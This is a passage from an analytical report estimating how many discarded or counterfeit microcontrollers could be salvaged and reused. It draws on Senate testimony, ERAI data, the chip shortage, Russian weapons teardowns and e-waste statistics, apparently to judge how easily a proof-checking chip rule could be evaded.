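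The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, bought parts through an invented company. By the time of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts* (2011), it had ordered 13 parts and had results for seven, none of them authentic, according to the preliminary transcript. Four of the seven orders were for real part numbers, and laboratory tests suggested that the parts supplied had probably come out of older equipment. The other three were for part numbers that did not exist. All 13 sellers were in China. The GAO had chosen from among the lowest quotations, which made bad parts more likely, and in its final report, *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), it warns against generalising from the sample.

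Brian Toohey, then president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, also testified. He said that one American company, VisionTech, had imported nearly 60,000 counterfeit chips from China. He repeated an estimate from the 2008 *BusinessWeek* article that up to 15 per cent of the Pentagon's spare and replacement chips were counterfeit, but did not explain how it was calculated. The association's members sell new chips and lose money when customers buy used ones, so they had a reason to stress the danger.

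### Detected fraud and actual salvage

The million suspect parts can't all be counted as salvaged chips, because they included simpler components such as transistors, and some counterfeits have never been in a product. Toohey said that some factories made blank chips and added false markings to order. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Winning the Battle Against Counterfeit Semiconductor Products* (2013) states that most counterfeit chips are relabelled components and that they often come from electronic waste, but "often" is too vague to turn into a number.

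Most salvage would never have appeared in the committee's figures. A workshop that sells a used chip as used commits no fraud, so a Chinese manufacturer that knowingly buys one has nothing to report. American companies that found counterfeits usually did not report them either. Companies and government bodies together filed only 271 reports with the shared government and industry database in 2009 and 2010 combined. An earlier Commerce Department survey counted 3,868 counterfeit incidents in 2005 and 9,356 in 2008, but the rise may only mean that companies got better at finding them.

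Reported cases also tend to involve expensive chips. VisionTech took in nearly \$16 million between 2007 and 2009, or about \$270 for each counterfeit chip if it sold little else. An ordinary microcontroller costs about a dollar, so a dishonest dealer has much less to gain by relabelling one. Some dealers have done so anyway. Training slides from CALCE (2026), a reliability research centre at the University of Maryland, include a Motorola microcontroller among their examples of counterfeiting.

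Recent counts have the same weaknesses. ERAI, a company that collects reports of counterfeit and faulty components, recorded 748 parts in 2025, 29 per cent fewer than in 2024, according to Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report*. Most of the drop is due to 248 counterfeit fan assemblies in ERAI's *2024 Annual Report*, which the US government had reported in a single month. Without them, the fall is about 7 per cent. ERAI appears to count types of part, so one entry could represent a single chip or thousands. Its published categories do not show microcontrollers separately.

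About 60 per cent of the parts reported to ERAI in 2025 were obsolete, which suggests that many buyers turn to unofficial dealers when the manufacturer no longer makes what they need. But 36 per cent were still in production, so scarcity can't be the only reason.

Police in Shenzhen have broken up a ring that relabelled discarded chips as products of Infineon, Texas Instruments and other Western companies. The investigation took four months and led to at least one arrest, according to Tom's Hardware's *Police bust chip counterfeiting outfit in China*. The article relies on Chinese press reports and apparently dates from late 2025. The ring sold through shell companies that posed as agents for foreign suppliers, and its customers reportedly included makers of car and industrial electronics. The case shows that the trade survived Guiyu's clean-up. It doesn't help estimate the trade's volume,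 because the article gives no number of chips, and the products it discusses are mainly power and analog chips.

### How well the recovered chips worked

The clearest measurement comes from L-3 Display Systems, which made cockpit displays for military aircraft. In November 2010, it noticed that one memory chip's failure rate had risen from 8.5 to 27 per cent. An outside laboratory judged the chips to be suspected counterfeits. The Chinese supplier had chosen 18 chips for testing before the sale, all authentic, and then delivered more than 10,000.

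If the normal failure rate still applied, the suspect chips caused about 20 per cent of the units that would otherwise have passed to fail. The other four in five or so worked, at least at first. The laboratory's finding doesn't prove that the chips came from scrap, and a memory chip may fare differently from a microcontroller.

Sharpe heard a similar figure in Shenzhen. His interpreter told him that local manufacturers knowingly bought counterfeits at 70 per cent below the normal price and accepted that up to 15 per cent might not work. This is hearsay, but a discount that large would easily cover the losses.

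The ERAI data suggest the same. Of the suspected counterfeits reported in 2025, 24 per cent had passed an electrical test, 12 per cent had failed one, and the remaining 64 per cent apparently had no reported result. Two-thirds of those with a known result had therefore passed. Akhoundov thinks the true share is higher because companies often leave successful tests out of their reports.

Passing a test does not show how long a chip will last. Xilinx, which made the original version of the chips in the ice-detection module, told the committee that heat during removal could cause hidden damage and that nobody could predict the remaining life. A Boeing engineer who worked on the same aircraft said that many used parts are as reliable as new ones. Both had interests to protect, since Xilinx sold new chips and Boeing had supplied an aircraft with used ones. They may also both be right, because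 most salvaged chips could have years of life left even if an inspector can't tell which will fail early.

That uncertainty is unacceptable in a military aircraft, but it would matter much less to someone building a device to avoid a proof-checking rule. If a fifth of the chips are bad, a builder who wants 100 working ones needs to buy about 125 and test them. Early failures would hardly matter in a machine meant to run for a week, though they would be a nuisance in one meant to run for years.

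None of these figures comes from a controlled ageing test on a random sample of salvaged microcontrollers. Such a test would have to record each chip's earlier use and separate damage during removal from ordinary wear. For now, a reasonable estimate is that 80 to 85 per cent of the chips that dealers thought worth selling work on arrival. The share would probably be lower for unsorted chips taken from scrap.

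### Bounds on the number of microcontrollers

The Senate inquiry's figure of one million suspect parts in two years, or 500,000 a year, allows a minimum estimate. If half were salvaged chips, and about 5 per cent of those were microcontrollers, the same share as among chips in general, then American defence companies alone detected around 12,500 used microcontrollers a year. The number in circulation was surely many times higher, since those companies bought a tiny part of the world's chips and missed some of the counterfeits they received.

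Guiyu's revenue gives a maximum:

- The town's recyclers reported output of 2.2 billion yuan in 2008. If 80 per cent came from reuse, that was about \$250 million at the exchange rate of the time.
- Sharpe's 70 per cent discount implies that a used chip sold for perhaps 30 cents in Shenzhen. A workshop in Guiyu would have received less, so 10 cents is a cautious assumption.
- At 10 cents each, \$250 million would have bought 2.5 billion chips, including about 125 million microcontrollers.

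This maximum assumes that all the reuse revenue came from chips, when much of it came from repaired appliances, motors and other parts. If a fifth of the revenue came from chips, at 10 to 30 cents each, the estimate falls to between 8 and 25 million microcontrollers a year. Some workshops evaded tax, so their real sales may have been higher than the official figures, which would raise these estimates in proportion. For the industrial park in 2018, the same method gives a maximum of about 90 million.

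A worldwide figure is harder to defend. The total would exceed 3 billion microcontrollers a year if informal recyclers handled 40 million tonnes of electronic waste annually and sold as many of them per tonne as Guiyu's maximum implies. The real total must be far lower, because few other places had both villages that specialised in circuit boards and a large electronics market a few hours away.

All the revenue-based estimates reflect demand for used chips, and the supply was probably larger. The park has a plant that dissolves unwanted chips to recover their gold, with a capacity of 5,000 tonnes a year. At an assumed average weight of 0.3 grams per chip, that is about 17 billion chips, including more than 800 million microcontrollers. This would be over 4 per cent of all the chips shipped worldwide in 2022, which is implausible for one town, so the plant probably runs well below capacity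 or receives heavier parts. Even at a tenth of its capacity, it would destroy more than 80 million microcontrollers a year that workers had already removed from their boards. Some of those chips no longer work, but others probably end up there only because new ones are so cheap.

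## What have buyers done when new chips were cut off?

Buyers have mostly found other new chips. In the shortage of 2021 and 2022, manufacturers bought chips through brokers, redesigned products around whatever parts they could get, or made fewer products. Russia's arms makers have been under Western export controls since 2022. They used up old stock, switched some parts to Russian suppliers and bought new foreign chips through distributors in third countries.

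Executives and officials have told stories of buyers, including Russia, pulling chips out of washing machines and dishwashers. Nobody has published a count of such chips, and examinations of thousands of parts from Russian weapons have produced no direct evidence that Russia did this. But new chips kept reaching Russia and the other buyers, so salvage never had to supply much.

### The shortage of 2021 and 2022

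Carmakers cancelled chip orders when sales collapsed in early 2020, and makers of computers and other electronics took over the factory capacity. When demand for cars recovered, chipmakers had no spare capacity. Microcontrollers were among the scarcest parts because most come from older production lines, which they had little reason to expand.

The price a buyer paid depended on whether it had a supply contract. The average price of a microcontroller rose by only about 10% in 2021, according to IC Insights, but brokers charged far more. In September 2021, China's market regulator fined three distributors of car chips for driving up prices, citing chips that cost less than 10 yuan and sold for more than 400 yuan (about \$62). Some of the brokers' chips were probably used chips from China's recovery trade, but the share is unknown.

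Companies also changed their products. Tesla told shareholders in mid-2021 that its engineers were developing 19 new versions of its controllers, and Elon Musk said they had rewritten software for substitute chips within weeks. General Motors dropped heated seats from some models, and Peugeot went back to needle speedometers in one of its cars.

When none of this was enough, production stopped. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles and lose \$210 billion in revenue that year, or about \$27,000 per missing vehicle. With that much revenue at stake, a salvaged chip would have been worth hundreds of dollars to a carmaker. Carmakers still left assembly lines idle, which suggests that salvage could not meet their needs. They need very large numbers of identical parts with a known history, which somebody building a few machines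 to avoid a proof check would not need.

### The washing-machine report

In the best-known story of the shortage, a large industrial conglomerate was buying washing machines and tearing out the chips for its own modules. Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, told the story on an investor call on 20 April 2022 (ASML 2022). According to the trade website SupplyChainBrain, the conglomerate had told him about it the week before, and he did not name it.

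The evidence is therefore one executive's account of what one unnamed customer said. Tom's Hardware's *Industrial Firms Raid Washing Machines to Secure Prized Microchips* expands this into a practice of several large companies. According to the forum post *Why do you think they dismantled all those washing machines?*, which copies a press report, Wennink conceded that listeners might call the story an anecdote but added that "it happens everywhere". He may have meant the shortage rather than the dismantling, because he went on to talk about demand for chip technology that was 15 to 25 years old.

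Wennink also had a commercial reason to stress the shortage, since ASML sells the equipment that chipmakers need to expand. On the same call, he said demand showed no sign of weakening and far exceeded ASML's capacity, according to Electronics360's *ASML sees no signs of chip shortage improving* (2022). His story could still be true, since a company could easily have done what he described, but it gives no basis for estimating how many did.

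The practice was probably rare, because it was expensive. Tom's Hardware puts the price of a washing machine at \$400 or more. If the conglomerate needed one particular chip from each machine, it paid nearly 300 times the average price of an ordinary microcontroller, and more than six times the broker's price that Chinese regulators had punished as excessive. Paying that much makes sense only for an expensive product made in small numbers. Electropages' *Manufacturer resorts to salvaging chips from washing machines* (2022) guesses that the product was a speciality item with sales of a few hundred. For 300 units, the washing machines would cost about \$120,000, which a conglomerate might pay to finish an order worth millions.

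The report also may not describe salvage from waste. If the company bought new washing machines, it was diverting recently made chips from one product to another. Old machines would cost much less, but they vary in model and age, so the buyer would have to find enough with the right chip.

### Official claims about Russia

A similar story spread after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, when the United States and its allies restricted chip exports to Russia. In May, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, told a congressional hearing that Ukrainians had reported finding Russian equipment filled with chips from dishwashers and refrigerators (Taylor 2022, *Russian troops are resorting to dishwasher and refrigerator parts*). She was relying on anecdotes from Ukraine's prime minister, according to CBS News' *Russians are using semiconductors from kitchen appliances in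 military equipment*.

Other officials repeated the claim, which made it look better supported than it was. Ursula von der Leyen included it in her State of the Union address in September (European Commission, 2022). A few weeks later, Graves used an almost identical sentence in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves*. Both speeches also contain the same sentence about a three-quarters fall in car production, so probably one borrowed from the other or both drew on a shared briefing. They should not count as independent reports.

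Raimondo adds breast pumps to the list in Euromaidan Press' *US Commerce Secretary* and presents the practice as proof that the export controls were working. Kyrylo Budanov, Ukraine's intelligence chief at the time, made a similar claim in Espreso's *Russia disassembles washing machines, vacuum cleaners for microchips*. All these officials had a reason to want people to believe it, because the Americans and Europeans could cite it as evidence that sanctions were working and the Ukrainians could use it to argue for tighter ones.

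Trade statistics seemed to lend some support to the claim that Russia was taking parts from household appliances for military use. One former Soviet republic imported more European washing machines in the first eight months of 2022 than in the previous two years combined, and another tripled its imports of refrigerators. These figures come from a forum summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *Russia has cannibalized parts from Western household appliances for military purposes*. Bancroft's *Dishwashers not vital war industry after all, in one sense* offers a simpler explanation, which is that Russian households still needed appliances after sanctions disrupted the normal supply. It adds that Russia could easily buy the kind of chips they contain elsewhere.

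### The parts inside recovered weapons

The most detailed physical evidence comes from Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation whose investigators record the markings on captured or crashed weapons and ask manufacturers where the parts went. By 2025 it had documented well over 12,000 components in Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons used in Ukraine. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), a report written with the organisation, states that no evidence has been found that directly supports Raimondo's claim.

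The components bore the marks of about 300 companies based in at least 24 countries or territories. In a sample of 3,211 from Russian weapons, at least 52 per cent of those in missiles and 68 per cent of those in drones were foreign. Many, such as satellite-navigation modules and motion sensors, are types not found in dishwashers. Others, including microprocessors and voltage regulators, are similar to parts in household goods. CEPA, an American research institute, reports that inspectors have repeatedly found Western microcontrollers in four types of Russian missile.

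Other organisations' counts have grown as they examined more weapons. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) collects three of these counts. It is the first of two reports with that title and was released in September. The earliest count is from *Silicon Lifeline*, for which the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, examined 27 weapons and other military systems. The other two are from the KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, and Ukraine's anti-corruption agency. The two most recent counts are from Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Components in the aggressor`s weapon*, an online database, and ArmyInform's *Foreign Technology Is Killing Ukrainians* (2026).

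| Date of count | Organisation | Foreign components | Share from US companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | RUSI | 450 | 71% |
| June 2023 | KSE Institute | 1,057 | About two-thirds |
| February 2024 | Ukraine's anti-corruption agency | 2,797 | 72% |
| June 2025 | Ukrainian military intelligence | 4,876, in 170 weapons | Not stated |
| August 2026 | Ukrainian military intelligence | 5,816, in 202 weapons | Not stated |

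The counts probably overlap, so adding them would be a mistake. They also include only what investigators found in the wreckage, and a rising total may reflect more inspections.

Four American companies account for about 40 per cent of the nearly 2,500 components that the Senate subcommittee discussed with them. Army Technology gives the shares as 16 per cent for Analog Devices, 15 for Texas Instruments, and 5 each for AMD and Intel. ArmyInform reports that a new Russian cruise missile carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer, which could not have been salvaged from a refrigerator.

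### New chips, old stock or salvage

Manufacturers print a production date on many chips, which helps narrow down where a chip came from. A chip made a few months before the weapon crashed almost certainly did not come out of an old appliance. An older chip could have come from a military reserve, a distributor's shelf or a discarded machine.

At first, investigators found only older chips. In March 2023, Conflict Armament Research saw its first components made after the invasion. They dated from August 2022 and came from Lancet attack drones, according to The Kyiv Independent. The Senate subcommittee's September report records testimony that a growing percentage of the American chips in downed weapons had been made since the invasion.

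Some parts reached the battlefield within months of being made. Hayes describes an Iranian drone, recovered on 22 April 2023, with a power converter that a Chinese company had made in the second week of January. The Kyiv Independent reports that investigators could date only two parts in a new Russian drone recovered in January 2026. Both were American clock oscillators, one from February 2024 and the other from September 2025.

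Russia evidently also replaced many foreign parts with new domestic ones in a Kh-69 cruise missile that hit the Kyiv region in August 2024. Investigators dated 466 of the missile's components. Russian companies had made 29 per cent of those from 2021, but 90 per cent of those from 2023 and 94 per cent of those from 2024. Russian parts from 2023 alone made up 45 per cent of the total, so about half of all the dated components came from that year and were too new to have been salvaged from old appliances. This missile is unusual, though. In 20 drones of the Iranian Shahed type, all but 15 of the more than 1,400 components with an identifiable maker were foreign.

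Evidence from tracing also points this way. In *Testimony before the United States Senate*, Spleeters (2024) called the washing-machine story "at odds with facts" and said that Russia acquires chips through distributors in third countries. His organisation, Conflict Armament Research, had sent manufacturers more than a thousand requests to trace parts and received more than 350 responses, so the origin of most of those parts was still unconfirmed. Spleeters was also arguing that tracing works and deserves support. A chip from a scrapped dishwasher would be nearly impossible to trace.

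Chipmakers' representatives instead stressed to senators that most of the parts were basic chips made before the invasion and exempt from export restrictions, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. This claim would reduce the companies' responsibility, but it also fits the early finds, from when Russia was still using chips it already had, and like the other account it doesn't require salvage.

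Salvage may still have played a small part. Manufacturers confirmed to Conflict Armament Research that some of the components were counterfeit, and counterfeits are often used chips with new markings. The organisation's published samples also come mainly from missiles and drones, most of them recently built. A workshop could repair a radio or an armoured vehicle with a chip from a household appliance, and those samples would not show it. Chatham House, a British research institute, lists household appliances among the civilian goods that Russia's arms industry learned to cannibalise. Most parts with a known origin seem to have been bought new or taken from stock. The salvaged share is unmeasured but probably small.

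### How quickly Russia's supply recovered

Export controls at first cut Russia's imports of "battlefield goods", a category that includes chips and other equipment useful for weapons. According to KSE Institute figures, which the Senate subcommittee reproduced in September 2024, these imports fell from \$1.04 billion a month before the controls took effect to \$565 million a month in the first six months after. They returned to about their earlier level in the next six months, and averaged \$932 million a month from January to October 2023. Chip imports alone may have fallen further, since Graves claimed a drop of nearly 70 per cent in 2022.

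The salvage stories date mainly from this low point, when they were most plausible. By December 2024, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had concluded in its second report that the controls were ineffective at constraining Russia's war effort. It attributed Russia's continued supply to companies in third countries that bought goods and shipped them on to Russia. Byrne (2024), then at RUSI, told the subcommittee that in many cases imports of components had risen sharply after the invasion.

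Russian buyers faced delays and higher prices. In leaked emails described by The Kyiv Independent, one supplier promised to deliver Analog Devices chips in September or October 2022, several months late. Another told a defence company that it could still provide American brands, but at new prices.

Weak enforcement is part of the explanation. The December report found that the US agency responsible for export controls had a budget of \$191 million, roughly unchanged since 2010 after adjusting for inflation, and only 11 export control officers stationed abroad. From January to October 2023, Russia imported \$8.8 billion of high-priority goods in more than 800,000 transactions, far too many for 11 people to inspect. The average transaction was about \$11,000, which looks like ordinary commercial purchasing.

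### Nexperia and the memory shortage

A shorter interruption followed in October 2025. The Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant, which finishes most of its chips. Nexperia mainly makes diodes, transistors and simple logic chips, which are even cheaper than microcontrollers but just as necessary to a car. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico within weeks, while other carmakers used their reserves and looked for other suppliers. China began to allow some exports again in November. The interruption left little time to set up salvage, and transistors that cost a few cents are hardly worth removing from old boards.

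Computer memory is much easier to reuse than microcontrollers, which are soldered in place, differ from model to model and need new software. Memory for servers and desktop computers usually comes on standard modules that plug into a socket and hold no permanent program, so an owner can move one to another compatible machine in minutes. By late 2025, AI data centres were taking so much of the world's memory production that prices for other buyers had risen severalfold. Researchers at Microsoft had already designed a server in 2024 that used older memory from retired machines, in order to cut carbon emissions. It is unclear how much the shortage increased this kind of reuse, and even a large increase would be little evidence that buyers could reuse microcontrollers.

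### Why leaked chips make these cases weak evidence

| Episode | Main substitutes | Time to adjust | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of 2021 and 2022 | Brokers' stock, redesigned products, lower output | Weeks for the quickest redesigns; about two years for supply to recover | About 10% more on average in 2021; 40 times more in the worst broker sales |
| Russia since 2022 | Old stock, new chips through third countries, Russian parts | About a year for imports to recover | Higher, by an uncertain amount |
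| Nexperia, 2025 | Reserves, other suppliers, lower output | Weeks | Uncertain |

Buyers in all three episodes could still get new chips that worked like the ones they had lost. Nearly everybody will choose a new chip as long as it costs less than finding, removing and testing an old one. Salvage played a small role because it cost more than the alternatives, so that role is no measure of how many chips it could have supplied.

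A smuggled microcontroller was valuable to a Russian missile factory because it was the same as a legal one. But if a rule made all new microcontrollers require a proof before they let a machine act, smuggling one would not help an evader unless he could also defeat the check. Buyers would then turn from distributors to warehouses of legacy chips, and after that to salvage.

Traders have little reason to invest in sorting and testing old chips if normal supply may return within months, but a permanent rule would give them one. Guiyu's recyclers had decades to build their trade, whereas Russia's imports recovered within about a year.

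These cases are much better evidence on whether a rule could cover every new chip. The coalition restricting exports to Russia has 39 members, including many of the largest exporters of sensitive technology. New chips from their companies still reached Russian weapons within months of manufacture. Russia also made more of its own parts. If a few factories kept producing microcontrollers without proof checks, evaders would probably buy from them, and the number of existing microcontrollers would matter much less.

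## What share of discarded microcontrollers could be used again?

Probably between 0.2 and 1 per cent of discarded microcontrollers could go into new devices at ordinary prices. That would be about 25 to 130 million of the roughly 13 billion chips retired each year. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of about eight in either direction, mainly because nobody has measured how many discarded chips are of a type that a builder could identify and get in quantity.

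*The reuse of electronic components from waste printed circuit boards* (2023), a critical review, finds that most components still work well when their boards reach a recycler. But a working chip is useful only if it survives removal from its board, reaches someone who can identify it, and can be reprogrammed. A simple count of chips therefore overstates how many could be used again.

### Multiplying the fractions

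The usable share is a product of four fractions:

Usable share = collected intact × suitable type × reprogrammable × working after removal

Suppose that recyclers collect 10 per cent of discarded chips in one piece, 5 per cent of those are of a suitable type, half of the suitable ones accept a new program, and 80 per cent of the remainder work after removal:

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.002, or 0.2 per cent

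That is about 26 million chips a year, close to the top of the range estimated for Guiyu at its peak. The match only weakly supports the example, because Guiyu's sales depended on demand for used chips.

### Equipment that recyclers never get, or shred

Most microcontrollers are in the kinds of equipment that people recycle least. The Global E-waste Monitor (2024) gives a documented collection rate of 12 per cent for small equipment, such as toys and e-cigarettes, and 22 per cent for phones, laptops and other small computing equipment. These two categories contained nearly three-quarters of the microcontrollers retired in 2025. If the rest are collected at the average rate for all electronic waste, 22.3 per cent, then between 15 and 22 per cent of retired microcontrollers are documented as collected. The rates are by weight, so they are only a rough guide to numbers of chips.

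The e-waste collection rate is 42.8 per cent in Europe, 11.8 per cent in Asia and 0.7 per cent in Africa. The Global E-waste Monitor projects that the world average will fall to 20 per cent by 2030, because waste is growing faster than recycling.

Many recyclers shred the equipment they collect to recover the metal, which destroys the chips. If half of the collected equipment is shredded, 7 to 11 per cent of retired chips come out of recycling intact, so the 10 per cent in the example is reasonable for formal recycling.

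Informal collectors handle even more. The *Global e-Waste Monitor 2024* (2024), from the United Nations training institute UNITAR, puts collection and recycling outside formal systems at 16 million tonnes in 2022, or about 26 per cent of all electronic waste. The worldwide total is higher, because that figure covers only high- and upper-middle-income countries and informal workers also handle most of the waste in poorer ones. Some take boards apart by hand and save the chips, while others burn the boards or treat them with chemicals. According to the ITU (2024), the UN's telecommunications agency, about 3.3 million tonnes also moved from rich countries to poorer ones in uncontrolled shipments in 2022. This brings some boards to places where dismantling them by hand is affordable.

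Much of the uncollected equipment is in people's homes. Switzer, Marcano and colleagues report in *Junkyard Computing* (2021) that owners neither throw away nor recycle 60 to 70 per cent of smartphones. Americans retire about 150 million phones a year, so recovering a tenth of the phones retired in the past five years would yield 75 million.

*Opportunities and Challenges in Securely Reusing and Repurposing Mobile Devices* (Roty, Mühlberg and Determe, 2026) cites a much larger figure, an industry estimate that 5.3 billion phones became waste in 2022. But manufacturers make only about 1.2 billion smartphones a year (Euronews, 2025), so the estimate probably includes phones that had been lying in drawers for years, and treating it as an annual supply would be a mistake.

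### Chips that nobody can identify

A chip is suitable if a builder can identify it, find its documentation and get it in batches large enough to be worth the effort. *Too cheap to matter* (Friday, Roussilhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where participants took apart a digital pregnancy test, a bicycle light, a tool charger and some very cheap toys. Most of the microcontrollers they found had 16 to 20 pins.

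Identifying the chips was difficult. Searches for many part numbers turned up nothing useful or only unrelated products, and a surprising number of chips had no markings. When the participants did find a datasheet, it was usually in Chinese and often covered a whole family of chips, so they had to work out which chip in the family they had. In the cheapest products, the bare silicon was glued to the board under a blob of black resin, and removing the silicon would probably destroy it.

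These chips can be quite capable. Friday and colleagues found a 32-bit microcontroller in a disposable vape. The cheapest chip in the same range costs about 10 cents in bulk, runs at 24 MHz and has 3 KB of working memory, more than the 8-bit chip on an Arduino Uno. But at that price, almost nobody would bother to recover one while new ones are available.

The workshop covered only a few products and did not estimate what share of chips would be suitable, so the 5 per cent in the example is an assumption. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 per cent. A builder who insists on one part number can use very few discarded chips, but redesigning the device around each new batch makes many more of them usable.

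### Fixed and locked programs

Some chips can never run a new program. In the oldest kind, the factory builds the program into the silicon. A *one-time-programmable* chip leaves the factory blank, and the device maker writes a program to it once. Both kinds are cheap and are most common in simple, high-volume goods such as toys, remote controls and small appliances.

Most other microcontrollers have rewritable flash memory, but the device maker may have locked it. The usual lock stops competitors from copying the program but often leaves the chip reusable. Stricter locks permanently prevent changes or make the chip reject any program without the manufacturer's digital signature.

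Manufacturers don't publish figures for these categories, so the shares below are rough estimates.

| Category | Estimated share of discarded ordinary microcontrollers | Accepts a new program? |
|---|---|---|
| Program built in or written once | 15 to 35% | No |
| Permanently locked, or requires the manufacturer's signature | 10 to 25% | Not without the manufacturer |
| Rewritable, including most chips with a copying lock | 40 to 75% | Usually |

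The range for fixed programs is based on an IC Insights forecast in Design & Reuse's *MCU Market on Migration Path to 32-bit and ARM-based Devices*. IC Insights predicted that 6.7 billion 4-bit and 8-bit chips, 7.9 billion 16-bit chips and 4.5 billion 32-bit chips would ship in 2013. The 4-bit and 8-bit chips, which include most of those with fixed programs, made up 35 per cent of the total. If half of them had fixed programs, that would be about 17 per cent of the total. These proportions are approximate because the forecast total was about a fifth too high and apparently included smartcards.

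Appliances from around 2013 are now reaching the scrapyard. Later waste will contain more 32-bit chips, which nearly always have flash memory but are also more likely to check signatures. The share that can be reprogrammed could therefore rise or fall.

### Removal, testing and labour

Removing a chip can bend its pins or damage it with heat. An estimated 80 to 85 per cent of chips sold used work on arrival, but dealers had already chosen those chips as worth selling. A smaller share of unsorted scrap chips would work, so a reasonable range is 60 to 90 per cent, which extends further below that estimate than above it.

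Companies that salvage chips concentrate on expensive ones. IC Recovery, an American firm, removes higher-value chips from boards in bulk for paying clients and certifies that they work, according to Resource Recycling. Its parent company developed the process in 2012 but began selling it only during the pandemic chip shortage. I-Connect007, a trade publication, also says salvage focuses on parts that are valuable or slow to arrive. When I-Connect007 published *Knocking Down the Bone Pile*, the industry still had no finished standard for reclaimed components.

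TechInsights forecast that an ordinary microcontroller would sell for about \$1.01 on average in 2025. That would pay for about four minutes of work at \$15 an hour. Conventional recycling neglects components because disassembly and sorting are complex and expensive, according to *Measuring the Recyclability of Electronic Components to Assist Automatic Disassembly and Sorting* (2024).

The cost per chip depends heavily on the size of the batch, because someone has to identify each type and prepare a test for it whether there are ten chips or ten thousand:

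Cost per working chip = (handling cost + preparation cost / chips in batch) / share that work

Suppose handling takes two minutes per chip, preparation takes eight hours per type, and 80 per cent of the chips work. The labour cost would then be:

| Chips of one type | At \$15 an hour | At \$3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | \$15.60 | \$3.10 |
| 100 | \$2.10 | \$0.43 |
| 10,000 | \$0.64 | \$0.13 |

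These figures exclude the cost of equipment and scrap. They may explain why chip recovery grew in a town with low wages and villages that specialised in circuit boards. A recycler who receives a few units of each of thousands of products would lose money on nearly all of them.

### Keeping the whole board

A builder can avoid removing the microcontroller by reusing the whole circuit board. A bare microcontroller needs a steady power supply, often a separate clock, and connections to everything it controls. The old board already has these. Many boards also have the transistors that switch larger currents. The vape board, for example, has a microcontroller that controls a heating element, a battery and a small display.

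Reusing whole boards also allows the use of chips that would not survive removal, including those under resin, although many of these probably have fixed programs. However, the board's shape and the connections to each pin are already fixed. Somebody has to trace those connections for every model, so missing documentation is a problem for boards as well as chips.

Researchers have built tools for both approaches. *ecoEDA* (2023) is about designing new circuits around salvaged parts, and describes a discarded robot vacuum cleaner that contained more than 500 components. *Frankenstein's Toolkit* (2023) starts from consumer products, and its methods include reprogramming their microcontrollers and tapping the products' internal signals. It notes a long-standing assumption that computing devices are poorly suited to salvage.

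### Second lives for phones and graphics processors

The best-documented reuse projects reuse units much larger than a chip, such as phones. Switzer and colleagues built a small server from ten Pixel 3A phones, replacing Android with a version of Linux. In a simulated hotel-booking service, it handled 4,000 requests per second, about as many as a rented Amazon server, though it took longer to answer each one. The phones and their electricity would cost \$1,027.60 over three years, compared with \$40,404 to rent the Amazon server. Depending on the task, the Amazon server caused 10 to 19 times as much carbon pollution per request as the phones.

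The cost comparison favours the phones because it compares the cost of owning them with a retail rental price and leaves out labour. Batteries would need replacing about every two years, and each replacement takes ten minutes. The team also bought working phones of one model on eBay, so other people had already collected and sorted them.

Ngoy, Dar and colleagues, in *Supporting Sustainable Computing by Repurposing E-waste Smartphones as Tiny Data Centres*, repurposed four old Nexus 5 phones for about 8 euros each. A Raspberry Pi 4 was about five times as fast as one phone on a standard arithmetic test. In their demonstration, a phone averaged temperature, humidity and light readings and passed them on. A separate ESP32 microcontroller read the sensors, because phones generally lack the simple input and output pins needed for this. Old phones can therefore replace small computers more easily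 than they can replace microcontrollers.

Locks are a serious problem with phones. Roty and colleagues installed a working Linux system on the PinePhone, an unusually open model. They could not restore the processor's protected area for keys and other secrets, because errors in the memory settings kept crashing the system. They expect most discarded phones to be harder, since manufacturers control the security features and publish little documentation. Someone trying to avoid a proof check could do without the protected area, but could not use a phone that blocks new software.

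Retired data-centre equipment is much easier to reuse. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a system from 128 second-hand Nvidia V100 graphics processors and used motherboards, memory and network cards, and ran it for a year. The system cost about \$32,000 in 2024 and would have cost \$22,000 in March 2026, while a new system with eight Nvidia B200 processors cost \$600,000. The team stress-tested the used processors, rejected unsuitable ones and kept 10 per cent extra as spares.

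The used system saves less than its lower price suggests. The figures imply that on a language model with 8 billion weights, the whole used system produces about 12 times as many tokens per second per dollar of purchase price as the new one. On a model with 70 billion weights, the advantage shrinks to less than 20 per cent. With average grid electricity, the old processors also cause about 4 times the carbon emissions per token of the new ones on the smaller model, and more than 40 times on the larger one.

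Even so, the project shows how high the usable share can be when thousands of identical, well-documented units leave service together, which rarely happens with discarded microcontrollers.

### An operating system for scavenged parts

Collapse OS is a small operating system that Virgil Dupras wrote to preserve the ability to program microcontrollers after a collapse of civilisation. Hackaday described it in October 2019 in *Collapse OS, An OS For When The Unthinkable Happens*.

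In Collapse OS's *Why?*, Dupras expects the global supply chain to collapse before 2030, leaving billions of parts that nobody can manufacture any more. Microcontrollers would be among the most useful, but people need a computer to program them, and modern computers would break down beyond repair after some decades. Collapse OS is therefore meant to run on simple computers built from salvaged parts. Dupras admits that the project would be unnecessary after a mild collapse and useless after a severe one.

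He favours old 8-bit chips with long pins that pass through holes in a board, because people can wire them by hand. Most modern chips sit flat on the surface and need a custom-made board. The documentation covers four older processor families (the Z80, 8086, 6809 and 6502) and AVR microcontrollers, which the Arduino Uno uses. The four older families are not microcontrollers, because they need separate memory chips.

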